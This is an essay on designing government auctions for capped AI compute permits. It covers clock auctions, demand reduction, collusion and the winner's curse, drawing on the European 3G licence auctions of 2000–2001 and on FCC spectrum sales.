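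The price moves in steps, so it can overshoot. Suppose there are 100 permits. At $5,000, three labs ask for 60, 40 and 20, or 120 in total. At $6,000, they ask for 50, 35 and 10, which would leave five permits unsold. To avoid this, the auctioneer can ask labs to name the exact price at which they would cut back. Phillips Lytle (2026), a law firm's guide to a recent FCC sale, describes "intraround bids" of this kind. If the first lab would cut back at $5,400, the second at $5,700 and the third at $5,900, total demand is still 105 just below $5,900. At $5,900, the third lab is equally happy with 10 permits or 20, so the auctioneer gives it 15 and sells all 100 at that price.

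Labs that need a minimum quantity are harder to accommodate. Suppose the government offers 250,000 permits, and three labs each want 100,000 for a training run and have no use for fewer. Total demand is 300,000 until one lab drops out, then falls to 200,000, leaving 50,000 permits unsold. The government could refuse to let that lab withdraw completely, but the lab would then be paying for 50,000 permits it couldn't use, which is the exposure problem again. Carrying the unsold permits over to the next sale would do less damage.

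The FCC has moved towards clock auctions. In June 2026 it held its first sale since Congress let its auction authority lapse in 2023. Each licence had its own clock, and companies said yes or no at each price. The FCC's *Auction 113* page shows that 17 companies qualified and seven won 200 licences for $3.57 billion, after 72 rounds. For its next big sale, the FCC (2026) has proposed treating blocks of spectrum as interchangeable. Companies would first bid on how many blocks they want, and a second phase would decide which frequencies each company gets. A compute auction could skip the second phase.

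A compute auction could also be much quicker than a spectrum auction. Clock auctions for electricity, gas and emission allowances typically take six to twelve rounds, so a government could auction compute permits every month or quarter if they were short-lived.

### Why a large lab would ask for less than it wants

The main weakness of a uniform price is that a large buyer can lower it by asking for less. Suppose two permits are for sale and the price is the highest losing bid. Lab A wants both and values each at 10. Lab B wants one and values it at 8.

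If both labs bid honestly, A offers 10 for each of two permits and B offers 8 for one. A wins both and pays the highest losing bid, B's 8, for each. It pays 16 in total for permits worth 20, a profit of 4.

If A asks for only one permit, there are two bids for two permits, so no bid loses and the price is zero. A gets a permit worth 10, so its profit is 10.

A is far better off asking for only one permit, but the government's revenue then falls from 16 to 0. One permit also goes to B, which values it at 8, instead of to A, which values it at 10. In a clock auction, A would ask for one permit in the first round, so demand would immediately equal supply and the price would stay at its starting level.

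Economists call this demand reduction. In the example, if A values each permit at a and B values one at b, A's profit is 2(a − b) when it buys both and a when it asks for only one. A does better by asking for one whenever b is more than half of a. A gains most from demand reduction when the two labs value permits about equally, as leading AI labs might well do.

The incentive also grows with the size of the buyer. Suppose a lab wants 400,000 permits, and asking for 10,000 fewer would lower the price per permit by $100. The lab would save $39 million on the 390,000 permits it still buys, so giving up the 10,000 is worthwhile unless they would have brought in more than $3,900 each in profit. A start-up that wants 10,000 permits in total has far less to gain from asking for fewer, because it would save the $100 on very few permits.

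In a uniform-price auction, a bidder who wants several units can gain by bidding less than they are worth to it, because its losing bid on the last unit may set the price of all the others. Many people have overlooked this. Ausubel and Cramton call the mistake the "uniform-price auction fallacy" and quote Milton Friedman and Merton Miller, both Nobel-winning economists, making it in a 1991 debate about how the US Treasury should sell its debt. Miller said that with a uniform price, "You just bid what you think it's worth." That is true if each bidder wants only one unit and pays the highest losing bid, because a bidder who wins nothing then always sets the price.

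In the final version of the paper (2014), Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues prove how general the problem is. They consider bidders who each value every unit equally, up to some maximum quantity, and who may be unsure what the units are worth. Under their assumptions, a uniform-price auction can reliably give the units to those who value them most only if every bidder has the same maximum and the supply is an exact multiple of it. If four labs each want exactly a third of the permits, honest bidding can work, because three labs take everything and the fourth, whose bid sets the price, gets nothing. If one lab wants 40% instead, it will sometimes win only part of what it asked for and also set the price, so it gains by bidding less than its true value for the last part.

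Even when the exact-multiple condition holds, honest bidding is only one possible result. Ausubel and colleagues give an example with two bidders and two units. Each bidder values its first and second unit equally, at some amount between 0 and 100 that the other bidder doesn't know. If each expects the other to bid honestly on both units, the best reply is to bid honestly too, and the seller earns 66.67 on average. But if each expects the other to bid seriously for only one unit, the best reply is to do the same. Each then gets one unit at a price of zero, and the average total value of the units to the winners falls from 133.33 to 100.

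The theorem is about sealed bids for identical units, and Ausubel and colleagues call the analogy with spectrum auctions crude. In a simultaneous ascending auction, companies formally pay their own bids, but the final prices of similar licences are so close that the incentive is much the same. PageNet's bidding in the FCC's first auction is direct evidence that companies respond to this incentive. In round 11, the paging company cut back from three large licences to two, although the price of a third was still below what it was worth to PageNet. It had concluded that continuing to compete for three would make all of them too expensive.

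Deutsche Telekom made the opposite choice in the German 3G auction of 2000. Ausubel and colleagues think it could probably have ended the auction after round 127 by settling for two blocks of spectrum. Instead, it kept bidding for a third for about 40 more rounds, still won only two, and paid about $2 billion extra. Researchers have also found substantial demand reduction in laboratory experiments and small online auctions. The reduction shrinks as more bidders take part but doesn't disappear.

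### What the remedies cost

A reserve price is the simplest remedy. In the example, suppose the government refuses to sell below 7. If A asks for one permit, it pays 7 and profits by 3. If it bids honestly for both, it pays 8 for each and profits by 4, so it bids honestly and the government collects 16. Any reserve between 6 and 8 would work. Below 6, A would still rather ask for one permit, and above 10 nobody would buy any. The government therefore needs a rough idea of what permits are worth, which is what it hoped to learn from the auction. Its estimate can be some way off, though, since even a reserve of 5 would bring in 10 instead of nothing.

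More competition has a similar effect. A third lab willing to pay 7 for one permit would stop A from getting a low price by asking for less. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) finds that adding bidders, units or both can significantly lessen demand reduction. A government can add bidders by letting cloud companies and smaller developers bid in the same auction as frontier labs.

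A more thorough remedy is to change what winners pay. In 1961, William Vickrey proposed a rule that charges each bidder the value its purchases take from the other bidders. If A takes both permits, B loses one worth 8, so A pays 8 in total and makes a profit of 12. A would make only 10 by asking for one permit, so it has no reason to hide its demand. Ausubel later designed a rising-price version. While the price is near zero, B wants only one of the two permits, so A is certain to win the other and gets it for nothing. When the price reaches 8, B drops out and A gets the second permit for 8.

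This gives the permits to the labs that value them most, but the government gets only 8, and the prices can look unfair. Suppose there are three permits and a third lab, C, wants one and values it at 9. A wins two and C wins one. Each has kept B from getting a permit that B values at 8, so each pays 8. A, the larger lab, therefore pays half as much per permit as C. A government could justify this to an economist, but probably not to a legislature already worried about the power of the biggest AI companies.

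The government could also make winners pay what they bid. A lab that bids less for its last permit then saves nothing on the others, provided its other bids stay the same. If the labs are alike and each values all its permits equally, Ausubel and colleagues find that this format can allocate the permits efficiently where a uniform price can't, and that it raises at least as much money. When the labs differ, both advantages can disappear. In the example, A could still offer almost nothing for one permit and get it, because B only wants the other one. The format also rewards companies that guess the final price well, and large companies are usually better at that.

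Demand reduction is probably worse in open auctions than in sealed ones, since companies can use early rounds to propose a division and see whether their rivals accept it. The auctioneer could also limit this signaling by publishing only the total demand after each round. But with three or four large labs, each could often work out from the total what the others were doing. A single round of sealed bids would prevent such signals, but the labs would learn nothing from each other about what permits are worth.

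There is also a case for tolerating demand reduction, because when a large buyer asks for less, smaller ones get more, as B does in the example, and they get it cheaply. The US Treasury saw some evidence of this when it tried uniform pricing for some of its debt. The share of the five largest buyers was 10 percentage points lower in the auctions that had switched. Ausubel and colleagues prove that uniform pricing is inefficient, but they conclude that its help for small bidders may be a decisive point in its favour. Cheaper entry can also raise revenue if it attracts enough extra bidders.

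That argument is fairly strong for compute, because the government's main aim is to keep the total within the cap, and demand reduction doesn't affect the cap. Demand reduction does cost the treasury money and leave some permits with labs that value them a little less, though resale could partly correct the allocation. A uniform-price clock auction with a substantial reserve price therefore looks like the best starting point. The reserve would matter more than in most such auctions because, with so few large buyers, it might often be the final price. Ausubel's version would be better if a government cared mainly about giving permits to the labs that value them most and could defend charging different prices for identical permits.

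### The private market for computing time

In July 2025, Milgrom's consulting firm Auctionomics and OneChronos, which runs a stock exchange based on auctions, announced that they would build a market for computing capacity. They described it as the first financial market of its kind and called compute the world's largest unhedged asset, meaning that companies had no good way to insure against changes in its price. Their plan does not include a cap on compute.

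At the time, an AI company that needed computing time would typically call a cloud provider and ask for a quote. According to Bloomberg, the planned market would instead use package bids, because buyers care about combinations. One buyer might need an uninterrupted block of time, while another would accept interruptions for a discount. A third might prefer Nvidia's newer B200 chips but take more hours on H100s if those cost slightly less. Buyers would write their requests in ordinary English, software would turn them into formal bids, and the exchange would look for the best match among all buyers and sellers. Any buyer could later resell time it didn't need.

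A simple clock auction would do for compute permits. An economist who helped devise the spectrum auction format is using package bids for compute because computing time varies by chip, place and hour. But a government selling permits can define them all to be the same and leave each lab to find suitable chips.

The two markets also differ in supply. In a private market, the sellers own chips and can build more. If the price of an hour on an H100 rises well above the cost of providing it, data-centre companies will add capacity until the price falls, so the market may well increase the total amount of computing. Auctionomics expects it to expand investment. In an auction of capped rights, the state is the only seller, and it doesn't issue more permits when the price rises. The money goes to the treasury instead of the owners of the chips.

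A private market would still be useful to a government that decided on a cap. A permit is worth roughly the scarcity rent, which is the difference between the rental price of computing under the cap and the cost of providing it. If an hour rents for $3 and costs $2 to provide, a permit for that hour is worth about $1. Public rental prices would therefore help a government choose a reserve price and help small labs decide how much to bid.

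Some such prices now exist. Smalera (2026), in *Kalshi priced compute. OpenAI's exposure may be different*, reports that in July 2026 the prediction market Kalshi launched contracts on the hourly cost of renting three types of Nvidia chip, for periods up to a year ahead. Companies can use these contracts to bet on the rental price or insure against changes in it, but the contracts don't supply computing time. Smalera points out that the best-known private AI companies arranged their compute through long-term contracts years ago. Rental prices may therefore be a poor guide to how much the largest labs, which would be the main bidders, would pay for permits.

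## Why did similar 3G licences fetch 650 euros a head in Britain and 20 in Switzerland?

Between March 2000 and September 2001, nine Western European governments auctioned licences for 3G phone service. They raised more than $100 billion in all, but prices varied widely. Britain received €650 per inhabitant and Switzerland received €20. At the British price, the Swiss government would have collected about $4 billion instead of $121 million.

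The licences were much alike. Klemperer (2001), in *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, reports that most analysts expected licences to be worth roughly the same per head across Western Europe, with slightly lower values in small countries and slightly higher ones in rich or central countries. Switzerland is small but rich and central, so its licences should have been worth about as much per head as Britain's.

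The table covers all nine sales. An incumbent is a company that already ran a mobile network in the country. The revenue totals come from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and the amounts per head come from Klemperer. Most of the incumbent numbers come from van Damme's *The Dutch UMTS-Auction* (2002). UMTS is the European 3G standard.

| Country | Date | Format | Licences | Incumbents | Bidders | Revenue (US$ billion) | Euros per head |
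|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | March–April 2000 | Ascending | 5 | 4 | 13 | 35.4 | 650 |
| Netherlands | July 2000 | Ascending | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 170 |
| Germany | July–August 2000 | Ascending, 12 blocks | 4 to 6 | 4 | 7 | 46.3 | 615 |
| Italy | October 2000 | Ascending | 5 | 4 | 6 | 10.1 | 240 |
| Austria | November 2000 | Ascending, 12 blocks | 4 to 6 | 4 | 6 | 0.7 | 100 |
| Switzerland | December 2000 | Ascending | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 20 |
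| Belgium | March 2001 | Ascending | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 45 |
| Greece | July 2001 | Sealed bids if more than four bidders | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 45 |
| Denmark | September 2001 | Sealed bids | 4 | 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 95 |

### Britain's fifth licence

Incumbents had a big advantage in these sales. They already had customers, a known brand and masts that could carry the new equipment, so a 3G licence was worth more to them than to an entrant. Entrants knew this, and preparing a bid was expensive. When British officials thought they could offer only four licences, the same as the number of incumbents, they worried that nobody else would bid. So they planned to use Klemperer's Anglo-Dutch format, which ends with sealed bids.

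The engineers then found room for a fifth licence, which largely solved the problem, as Binmore and Klemperer (2001) explain in *The Biggest Auction Ever*. No company could win more than one licence, so at least one had to go to an entrant. The government also barred incumbents from bidding on licence A, the largest. Nine entrants took part. The government had spent over two years planning and advertising the sale, and paid its bankers, N.M. Rothschild, according to the number of bidders. Rothschild earned £4.77 million, more than forty times what the government spent on economic consultants.

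Bidding opened at just over £500 million for the five licences together. The first company dropped out in round 94, as the cheapest licence passed £2 billion, and four more followed almost immediately. The last three losers held out much longer. The auction ended after 150 rounds at £22.5 billion, five to ten times what the press had predicted. Because bidders kept switching to whichever licence looked cheapest, competition for one pushed up the price of the others.

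The entrant TIW paid £4.4 billion for licence A. Vodafone paid about £6 billion for licence B, which was slightly smaller. The £1.6 billion difference gives some idea of the discount that TIW got from not having to outbid Vodafone.

### Five Dutch licences for five Dutch operators

The Dutch government used the British format three months later, but it offered five licences in a market with five incumbents. It had originally proposed four. According to van Damme, most operators lobbied for six, presumably because they thought a larger supply would lower the price. KPN, the former state monopoly, lobbied for five. It had taken part in the preparations for the British sale and learned that newcomers would stay away if there were exactly as many licences as incumbents. The incumbents also kept newcomers out of the official consultation meetings, at one point arguing that the room was already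 too crowded.

Van Damme roughly estimates the incumbents' advantage. A customer who pays €40 a month, starting two years after the auction, is worth about €3,000 at a discount rate of 1% a month. An incumbent with a third of 6 million customers would take in €6 billion and spend €1 billion on its network, making the licence worth about €5 billion to it. An entrant with a tenth of the customers would take in €1.8 billion and spend a third more on its network than the incumbent, making the licence worth about €0.5 billion to it.

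Ten companies applied, but Sonera withdrew within days. Deutsche Telekom's mobile company joined forces with Ben, the smallest incumbent. Hutchison announced plans to cooperate with KPN elsewhere and dropped out. The cable company NTL left 20 minutes before the auction began. This left the five incumbents and Versatel, a small firm building fibre networks. Versatel had openly said it could not win. The day before the sale, it used its website to invite the incumbents to offer it a share in a licence or access to their networks. The incumbents would have to pay more as long as Versatel stayed in the auction.

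The government believed the law required it to sell every licence, so the minimum prices would fall to zero if nobody bid. Five of the six companies therefore passed in the first round. Three rounds later, KPN bid zero for one of the two large licences.

Prices then climbed slowly for over two weeks, until Telfort, another incumbent, threatened in a letter to sue Versatel for damages if it kept bidding. Versatel asked the government to exclude Telfort, but the government refused, and Versatel stopped bidding. Excluding Telfort would have ended the auction immediately, since only five bidders would have remained for the five licences. The sale raised less than €3 billion, although the government had forecast almost €10 billion.

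Van Damme points out that neither revenue nor a new entrant was an official goal, and that parliament had preferred low prices. Three of the five incumbents had also been operating for only about two years, so the market was already fairly competitive. This is a reasonable defence of the result, though not of the planning. Revenue per head measures how hard companies competed for licences, which may have little to do with how well the phone market works afterwards. Jehiel and Moldovanu's *The European UMTS/IMT-2000 Licence Auctions* treats the expected number of competitors as a main determinant of a licence's value. Britain could have raised more money by selling fewer licences, but its phone users would have had fewer companies to choose from.

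### Germany, Italy and Austria

Germany began its auction about a week after the Dutch one ended. It offered twelve blocks of spectrum, and each winner had to take two or three, so there could be four, five or six winners. Seven companies entered. Debitel dropped out at 55% of the British price per head, and the other six could then have taken two blocks each, but the two largest incumbents kept bidding for a third block for some time. The final price reached 94% of the British level.

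Italy, like Britain, had five licences and four incumbents. To avoid a repeat of the Dutch result, the government reserved the right to withdraw a licence if serious bidders did not outnumber licences. Klemperer thinks this was a mistake, because it would have left phone users with fewer networks just to make the auction look better. The Dutch sale had also already shown that one extra bidder might not be enough.

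Six companies entered the Italian auction. Sonera and Telefónica, which had both lost in Britain, bid together. Several weaker companies withdrew, and the government disqualified two others. Blu, a joint venture that included British Telecom, quit in less than two days, when the price was just above the reserve. The government had expected more than €25 billion and got less than €14 billion. Officials suspected that Blu had entered only to stop the government from withdrawing a licence, but an investigation found no evidence of this. *Bids for the UMTS system*, which models the Italian sale, finds that the starting price was too low for five licences.

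Austria copied the German format and attracted six bidders for its twelve blocks. A week before the auction, its largest operator, Telekom Austria, said publicly that it would be satisfied with two blocks if the others behaved similarly, but would bid for a third if a rival did. The reserve price was an eighth of what the German blocks had fetched per head. If a rival had held out until the price reached the German level, three blocks would have cost twelve times as much as two at the reserve price. Bidding stopped soon after it started, and each company took two blocks.

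### How nine Swiss bidders became four

Switzerland had three incumbents and offered four licences, so there was room for an entrant, as in Britain. Nine companies planned to bid. At least one other company hired consultants, learned that it had little chance against stronger rivals in an ascending auction, and gave up. The government also let companies make agreements until the last minute to bid jointly. In the week before the auction, the number of bidders fell from nine to four, so each could have a licence without competing.

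The government postponed the sale for a month and tried to change the rules. The remaining bidders objected that the original rules were legally binding, and Swisscom, the largest operator, threatened to sue. The auction took place in December and lasted three hours. Swissinfo's *Bidders fork out "paltry" sums for Swiss UMTS licences* (2000) reports that three companies each paid the minimum of 50 million francs and Orange paid 55 million.

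That minimum was about a thirtieth of the British and German prices per head. Five days before the planned start, the government's spokesman had predicted twenty times as much. If Switzerland had set the reserve price at half the predicted level, it would have earned ten times what it did or kept some licences for later. Britain had reserved the right to cancel its sale if too few bidders came, which also gave bidders less reason to combine.

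### The sales of 2001

By 2001, analysts valued 3G licences at around €50 per head. Belgium and Greece each offered four licences, but only the three incumbents in each country bid. They paid the reserve price, about €45 per head, and the fourth licence went unsold. Greece had offered easier payment terms if a fourth bidder appeared. Klemperer does not blame the auction format, since an entrant could have had a licence at the reserve price without outbidding anyone. Because of their reserve prices, both countries still earned more than twice as much per head as Switzerland had in a better market.

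Denmark had four incumbents and four licences, so it risked a repeat of the Dutch result. It chose sealed bids, with every winner paying the fourth-highest bid, and promised to keep the number of bidders secret so that the incumbents could not be sure whether they had a rival. One entrant bid and beat an incumbent to a licence, and revenue was almost double what most analysts had expected. Denmark's was the only one of the nine sales that tested sealed bids, so it is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for them.

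### Why the first sale drew the most bidders

A spare licence can't have been the whole reason for Britain's success, because Italy and Switzerland had one too. Britain also went first, in March 2000, when nobody knew which entrants were strong and many thought they had a chance. After 150 rounds of open bidding, firms knew roughly what their rivals would pay. Britain had 13 bidders, and no later sale had more than seven.

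Losing in Britain gave a company several reasons to stay out of later auctions. It had learned that it would probably lose again. If it wanted some spectrum, it could try to rent or buy part of a licence from a winner, and it could bargain better if it had not just revealed its top price by bidding. The winners had become stronger, because each new country added to a larger network. They had also learned how much a competitive auction could cost them, and had become better at forming joint ventures to avoid one.

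The FCC's 1995 sale shows how effectively a strong bidder can discourage others. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer 2002) describes how Pacific Telephone, California's local phone company, bid for the Los Angeles mobile licence. It told the *Wall Street Journal* that anyone who took California away from it would never make any money. It also hired a leading auction theorist to explain the winner's curse to its competitors, meaning that a rival who outbid the company that knew the market best had probably overestimated the licence's value. Los Angeles sold for $26 per head. Chicago, whose main local phone company was not allowed to bid, sold for $31, although companies considered it a less valuable market.

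### Messages in the bids

Even when several companies enter, they may divide the licences among themselves instead of competing for them. The clearest case is a German sale of second-generation spectrum in 1999. The government offered ten blocks, and each new bid had to be at least 10% above the last. Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1–5 and 20 million on blocks 6–10. Its only serious rival, T-Mobil, bid less.

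Adding 10% to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. T-Mobil concluded that Mannesmann was offering to split the spectrum, with each company paying 20 million marks for its half. T-Mobil bid 20 million on blocks 1–5 and did not bid on the other five. The auction ended after two rounds. A T-Mobil manager later said that there had been no agreement, but that the company had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid as an offer.

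Bidders can also use their bids to threaten rivals. In an FCC auction in 1996–97, U.S. West and McLeod were competing for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. U.S. West then bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two licences in Iowa, where McLeod had been winning and U.S. West had shown no interest. Most bids were in whole thousands, so McLeod understood what the last three digits meant. It gave up Rochester and outbid U.S. West in Iowa, so the threat cost U.S. West nothing. *Auctions* (Klemperer, 2004) reports that other American bidders put phone numbers in the final digits.

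In the German 3G sale, Mannesmann ended several bids with the digit 6, apparently to suggest that six companies should share the spectrum. Another bidder, MobilCom, told a newspaper that Debitel could use MobilCom's network if it failed to win a licence, and save the cost of buying one. Debitel's shares rose 12%. The government did not punish MobilCom. Excluding it might have ended the auction at about 3% of the eventual price.

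A seller can easily prevent some of this by requiring round-number bids, fixing the size of each increase and hiding who made which bid. In a clock auction for compute, the labs would not name prices, and the government could make them state their demand in whole thousands of permits. It would be harder to stop a lab from saying in an interview that it would be happy with a fifth of the total.

Sealed bids don't always solve the problem either. Suppose there are 100 permits, two labs want to split them equally, and the highest losing bid sets the price for everyone. Each lab bids $50,000 per permit for only 50 permits. No bid loses, so both pay only the reserve price. To win a 51st permit, a lab would have to bid more than $50,000 for it, and its rival's losing bid would then set a price of $50,000 for all 51. Neither lab has a reason to break the arrangement, and they may never have to discuss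 it.

Britain's electricity regulator believed that power companies were colluding in roughly this way in the 1990s. Klemperer considers such markets especially vulnerable because the same companies meet so often that they can learn to cooperate and to punish each other. Frequent compute auctions would have the same weakness. These threats are harder to construct when bidders are unsure how many permits will be on sale, so a government could keep the exact number secret until the bids are in.

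### How much was due to the falling market?

An alternative explanation for the fall in prices is that investors lost faith in 3G. An index of European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British and Swiss sales, and had lost over two-thirds of its value by the time of the Danish sale. Licence values were even more sensitive to expectations than share prices, because a licence is worth the difference between two large amounts, future revenue and the cost of building a network. If a company expects revenue of €10 billion and costs of €8 billion, a 10% fall in expected revenue halves the value of the licence.

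Klemperer points out that a steadily falling market can't explain the low Dutch price. Britain raised €650 per head in April, the Netherlands €170 in July, and Germany €615 in August. The Dutch government had been so confident of receiving over €600 per head that it cancelled its July bond issue.

The timing argument doesn't work for Switzerland, whose sale was the last of the six held in 2000, so Klemperer relies mainly on forecasts and share prices there. In the week before the planned Swiss auction, analysts still expected €400–600 per head, down from as much as €1,000 after the British sale. When the fifth bidder dropped out, Swisscom's share price jumped. After allowing for movements in the wider market, Roland Meeks estimates the gain at about €570 per head of expected licence payments, with a margin of error of €320 either way. Even the low end of that range, €250, is far above the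 €20 the bidders paid.

Klemperer thinks a good auction would have raised at least €300 per head in every sale held in 2000. If Switzerland could have raised exactly €300, a rough calculation would attribute €350 of its €630 gap with Britain to the falling market and the other €280 to the lack of competition. If Switzerland could have raised €500, the lack of competition would explain €480 of the gap. Klemperer accepts that the market was the main cause of low prices in the 2001 sales.

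Klemperer had a stake in the debate, because he advised the British government and promoted the sealed-bid designs he thinks other countries should have used. But he had warned about the Dutch design before the sale, and other economists also blamed the auction rules. Wolfstetter (2001), in *The Swiss UMTS Spectrum Auction Flop*, attributes the Swiss result to both the market and the British format, and thinks Switzerland should have borrowed from the German and Austrian design. That advice is doubtful, because although Austria earned five times as much per head as Switzerland, Klemperer attributes this to Austria's higher reserve price.

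### Who would bid for American compute?

Five American companies train models at or near the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models and run two of the largest cloud businesses. All seven could plausibly bid for a large share of a national allowance. Start-ups such as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, might bring the total to around a dozen.

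The seven companies are closely connected, though their number looks respectable next to the European sales. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon have all invested in Anthropic. Google also owns several percent of SpaceX. If a government treated any shareholding as a link, six of the seven would form a single group, and Meta would be its only competitor.

A minority stake weakens competition between two companies, though it does not make them a single bidder. Suppose a cloud company owns 25% of a lab. If it bids harder for permits and raises the lab's bill by $1 billion, it loses $250 million through its stake. It therefore has some reason to ask for fewer permits.

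Some potential bidders in Britain were also linked by ownership. British Telecom and Securicor jointly owned the operator Cellnet, and the government would let only one of the three win a licence. Binmore and Klemperer designed a preliminary auction to decide which of them could enter the main one, though its main purpose was to push them to settle the matter themselves. British Telecom bought out Securicor before the sale. When Vodafone took over Orange's parent company shortly before the auction, the government let both bid, on condition that they did not share information and that Vodafone sold Orange afterwards.

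Microsoft would be unlikely to sell its stake in OpenAI for a quarterly permit auction. Separate bidding teams would be more realistic, although Microsoft would still know that it owned part of OpenAI. A government could also count a large shareholder's permits together with the lab's when it applies a holding limit.

Cloud contracts would make joint bidding hard to police. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies that also compete with them. If the law required a permit for each chip, the data centre's owner might buy the permits and rent them out with the chips. A lab and its cloud supplier would then have an ordinary business reason to bid together, but each such deal could remove a bidder, as the last-minute partnerships did in Switzerland. Klemperer suggests that sellers should generally admit only companies and consortia that exist when the sale is first announced.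 For frequent compute auctions, labs could register their partners once a year.

Bidders could also divide compute permits among themselves more easily than British 3G licences. A British bidder won one whole licence or nothing, whereas labs could split permits in any proportion, as the Austrian phone companies did with their blocks. If there were 7 million permits and seven companies were content with a million each, the price would never rise above the reserve. The labs differ in size, so equal shares would be unlikely, but each company's share in the previous sale would be an obvious starting point. A lab that asked for more could expect its rivals to do the same next time.

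New labs, however, should find it easier to enter than 3G newcomers did. A start-up that wanted 1% of the permits could buy them at the going price, without having to outbid Google for an entire licence. If it made good use of each chip, it might be willing to pay more per permit than Google. Setting aside some permits for new labs could help further, although the British case suggests the government would collect less for those permits.

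Demanding entry requirements can also lower prices by deterring bidders. When Britain auctioned regional television franchises in 1991, every bidder had to prepare a detailed programming plan for the region. Most franchises sold for between £9 and £16 per head. In the Midlands, the existing broadcaster worked out that nobody else had written a plan, and won with a bid of a twentieth of a penny per head. If labs had to submit an elaborate safety plan to take part in a compute auction, a lab might likewise discover that it had no competition.

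With so few bidders, the reserve price might often be the final price, so it has to be legally binding, which the Dutch minimum was not. Governments are tempted to sell 3G licences at any price because unsold ones leave useful frequencies idle. Leaving compute permits unsold only makes the cap somewhat tighter, which is easier to defend if the government wanted to limit AI, although labs with idle chips would still complain.

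The government should not simply set each reserve at the last sale's price, because labs would then have another reason to keep that price low. Turkey made a related mistake in 2000, when it sold two phone licences one after the other and used the price of the first as the reserve for the second. One company bid far more for the first licence than it would have been worth with a competitor in the market. Nobody would pay that much for the second, so the company faced no new rival. Chip rental prices would be a safer basis for a compute reserve if no single bidder could move them much.

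## Did the winning bidders pay too much?

Critics attacked the Dutch and Swiss governments for selling 3G licences too cheaply, but in Britain and Germany they complained that the winners had paid far more than the licences were worth. The British press began saying so as soon as the auction ended. Within three years, several European phone companies had written off licences they had hardly used.

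A company can lose money on a licence without having made a mistake in buying it. But auctions also tend to produce mistakes, even when every bidder is competent.

### The winner's curse

Values are private when each bidder knows exactly what the item is worth to it and would not change that valuation on hearing what the others think. A collector who wants a painting for the living room is in roughly this position. In an open auction, the collector stops bidding when the price reaches what the painting is worth to them, so they can't overpay.

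Bidders have common values when the item is worth much the same to all of them but nobody yet knows how much. The standard example is the right to drill for oil. The amount of oil underground doesn't depend on who drills, but each company has only its own geologists' estimate, and the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win.

Suppose the true value is v, and each of n companies makes an independent estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between v − a and v + a. The estimates divide this range, which is 2a wide, into n + 1 gaps. On average the gaps are equal, so each is 2a/(n + 1) wide. The highest estimate lies one gap below the top of the range, so its average is

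v + a − 2a/(n + 1) = v + a(n − 1)/(n + 1)

If a licence is worth £10 billion and estimates can be up to £4 billion too high or too low, the highest of four estimates averages £12.4 billion, and the highest of nine averages £13.2 billion. This happens even though no company's estimate is biased, because the auction selects the highest one.

A careful company therefore asks what the licence would be worth if it won. Winning a sealed-bid auction would mean that its estimate was the highest of n, so it should subtract a(n − 1)/(n + 1) from that estimate. With three rivals and an estimate of £12.4 billion, that leaves £10 billion. If winners pay what they bid, a company would only break even at this price, so it has to bid less to make a profit. With eight rivals it should subtract £3.2 billion instead of £2.4 billion, although many people would instinctively bid more against a larger field.

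Three oil-company engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, described the problem of overpaying at auction in 1971, after finding poor returns on drilling rights that companies had won this way. Mackley's *3rd generation (3G) mobile telecommunication services* (2009) reviews the research that followed. One study of oil leases found that 62% were dry and that the average loss was $192,000 per lease. Another discounted future income at 5% a year instead of 12.5% and found that leases were profitable on average, but that 12 of the 18 firms had still bid too much. In laboratory auctions, small groups of students made some profit and larger groups lost money. In an experiment that gave students repeated attempts, only five of 69 worked out how to avoid overpaying.

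Open bidding helps companies avoid overpaying, because they can see when their rivals drop out. Suppose four companies estimate the value of the £10 billion licence at £7, £9, £11 and £13 billion. In a sealed auction, the most optimistic company knows only its own estimate, but in an open one it sees two rivals leave at around £7 billion and £9 billion. It then has three estimates, which average £9.7 billion, and a good reason to stop well short of £13 billion.

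Selling several similar licences also reduces the risk of overpaying. Britain had 13 bidders for five licences, so the bidding stopped when the sixth-strongest company dropped out. In the same example, the highest of 13 estimates is on average £3.4 billion too high, compared with £0.6 billion for the sixth-highest.

The value of a 3G licence was partly common to all bidders and partly private to each. The common part depended on future demand for mobile internet, which in 2000 was mostly guesswork. Incumbents also had a private advantage because they already had masts and customers, so a licence was worth more to them than to an entrant.

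### Three different complaints about 3G

People who say the 3G winners paid too much may mean that the companies made a mistake given what they knew, that the licences later turned out to be worth less than the companies paid, or just that the fees were high.

Overpaying is easy to confuse with losing money. Suppose a licence is equally likely to be worth £9 billion or £1 billion, an average of £5 billion. A company that pays £4 billion has made a good bet, though half the time it will lose £3 billion. Paying £6 billion is a bad bet because the company loses £1 billion on average, even though it has an even chance of gaining £3 billion.

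The fees were high. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, calculated in *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001) that they came to £21 million a year per megahertz when spread over the life of the licences. The figure for second-generation licences, whose fees officials had set, was £300,000. The sale raised £22.5 billion. In January 2000, the government's advisers had expected £1–3 billion, and the highest outside forecast that the National Audit Office found was £6 billion. But the advisers had not seen the bidders' business plans, so their forecast was a poor guide to what a licence was worth.

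An incumbent could also have good reason to pay more than it expected to earn from 3G. If a licence would bring in £3 billion and going without one would cost the existing business £2 billion in lost customers, the licence is worth £5 billion to that company.

Many licences also clearly turned out badly. In July 2002, Telefónica and Sonera stopped work on the German network they had planned together, and each took a charge of more than €4 billion, mainly for 3G licences. In May 2003, mmO2, formerly British Telecom's mobile business, reported a loss of about £10 billion after writing down its 3G licences and businesses it had acquired. A write-down like this means that a company no longer expects to earn back what an asset cost. It does not show that the price was foolish when the company agreed to it, because demand, technology and interest rates can change later. The same problem affects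 the oil studies, since the price of oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which made some bids worthwhile that had been too high.

Market sentiment had changed well before the write-downs. In November 2000, the agency that had run the British 3G auction offered 42 regional licences for wireless broadband and sold 16, for £38 million in total. Broadband was a different and less popular product, but bidders also said banks had become reluctant to back unproven technology.

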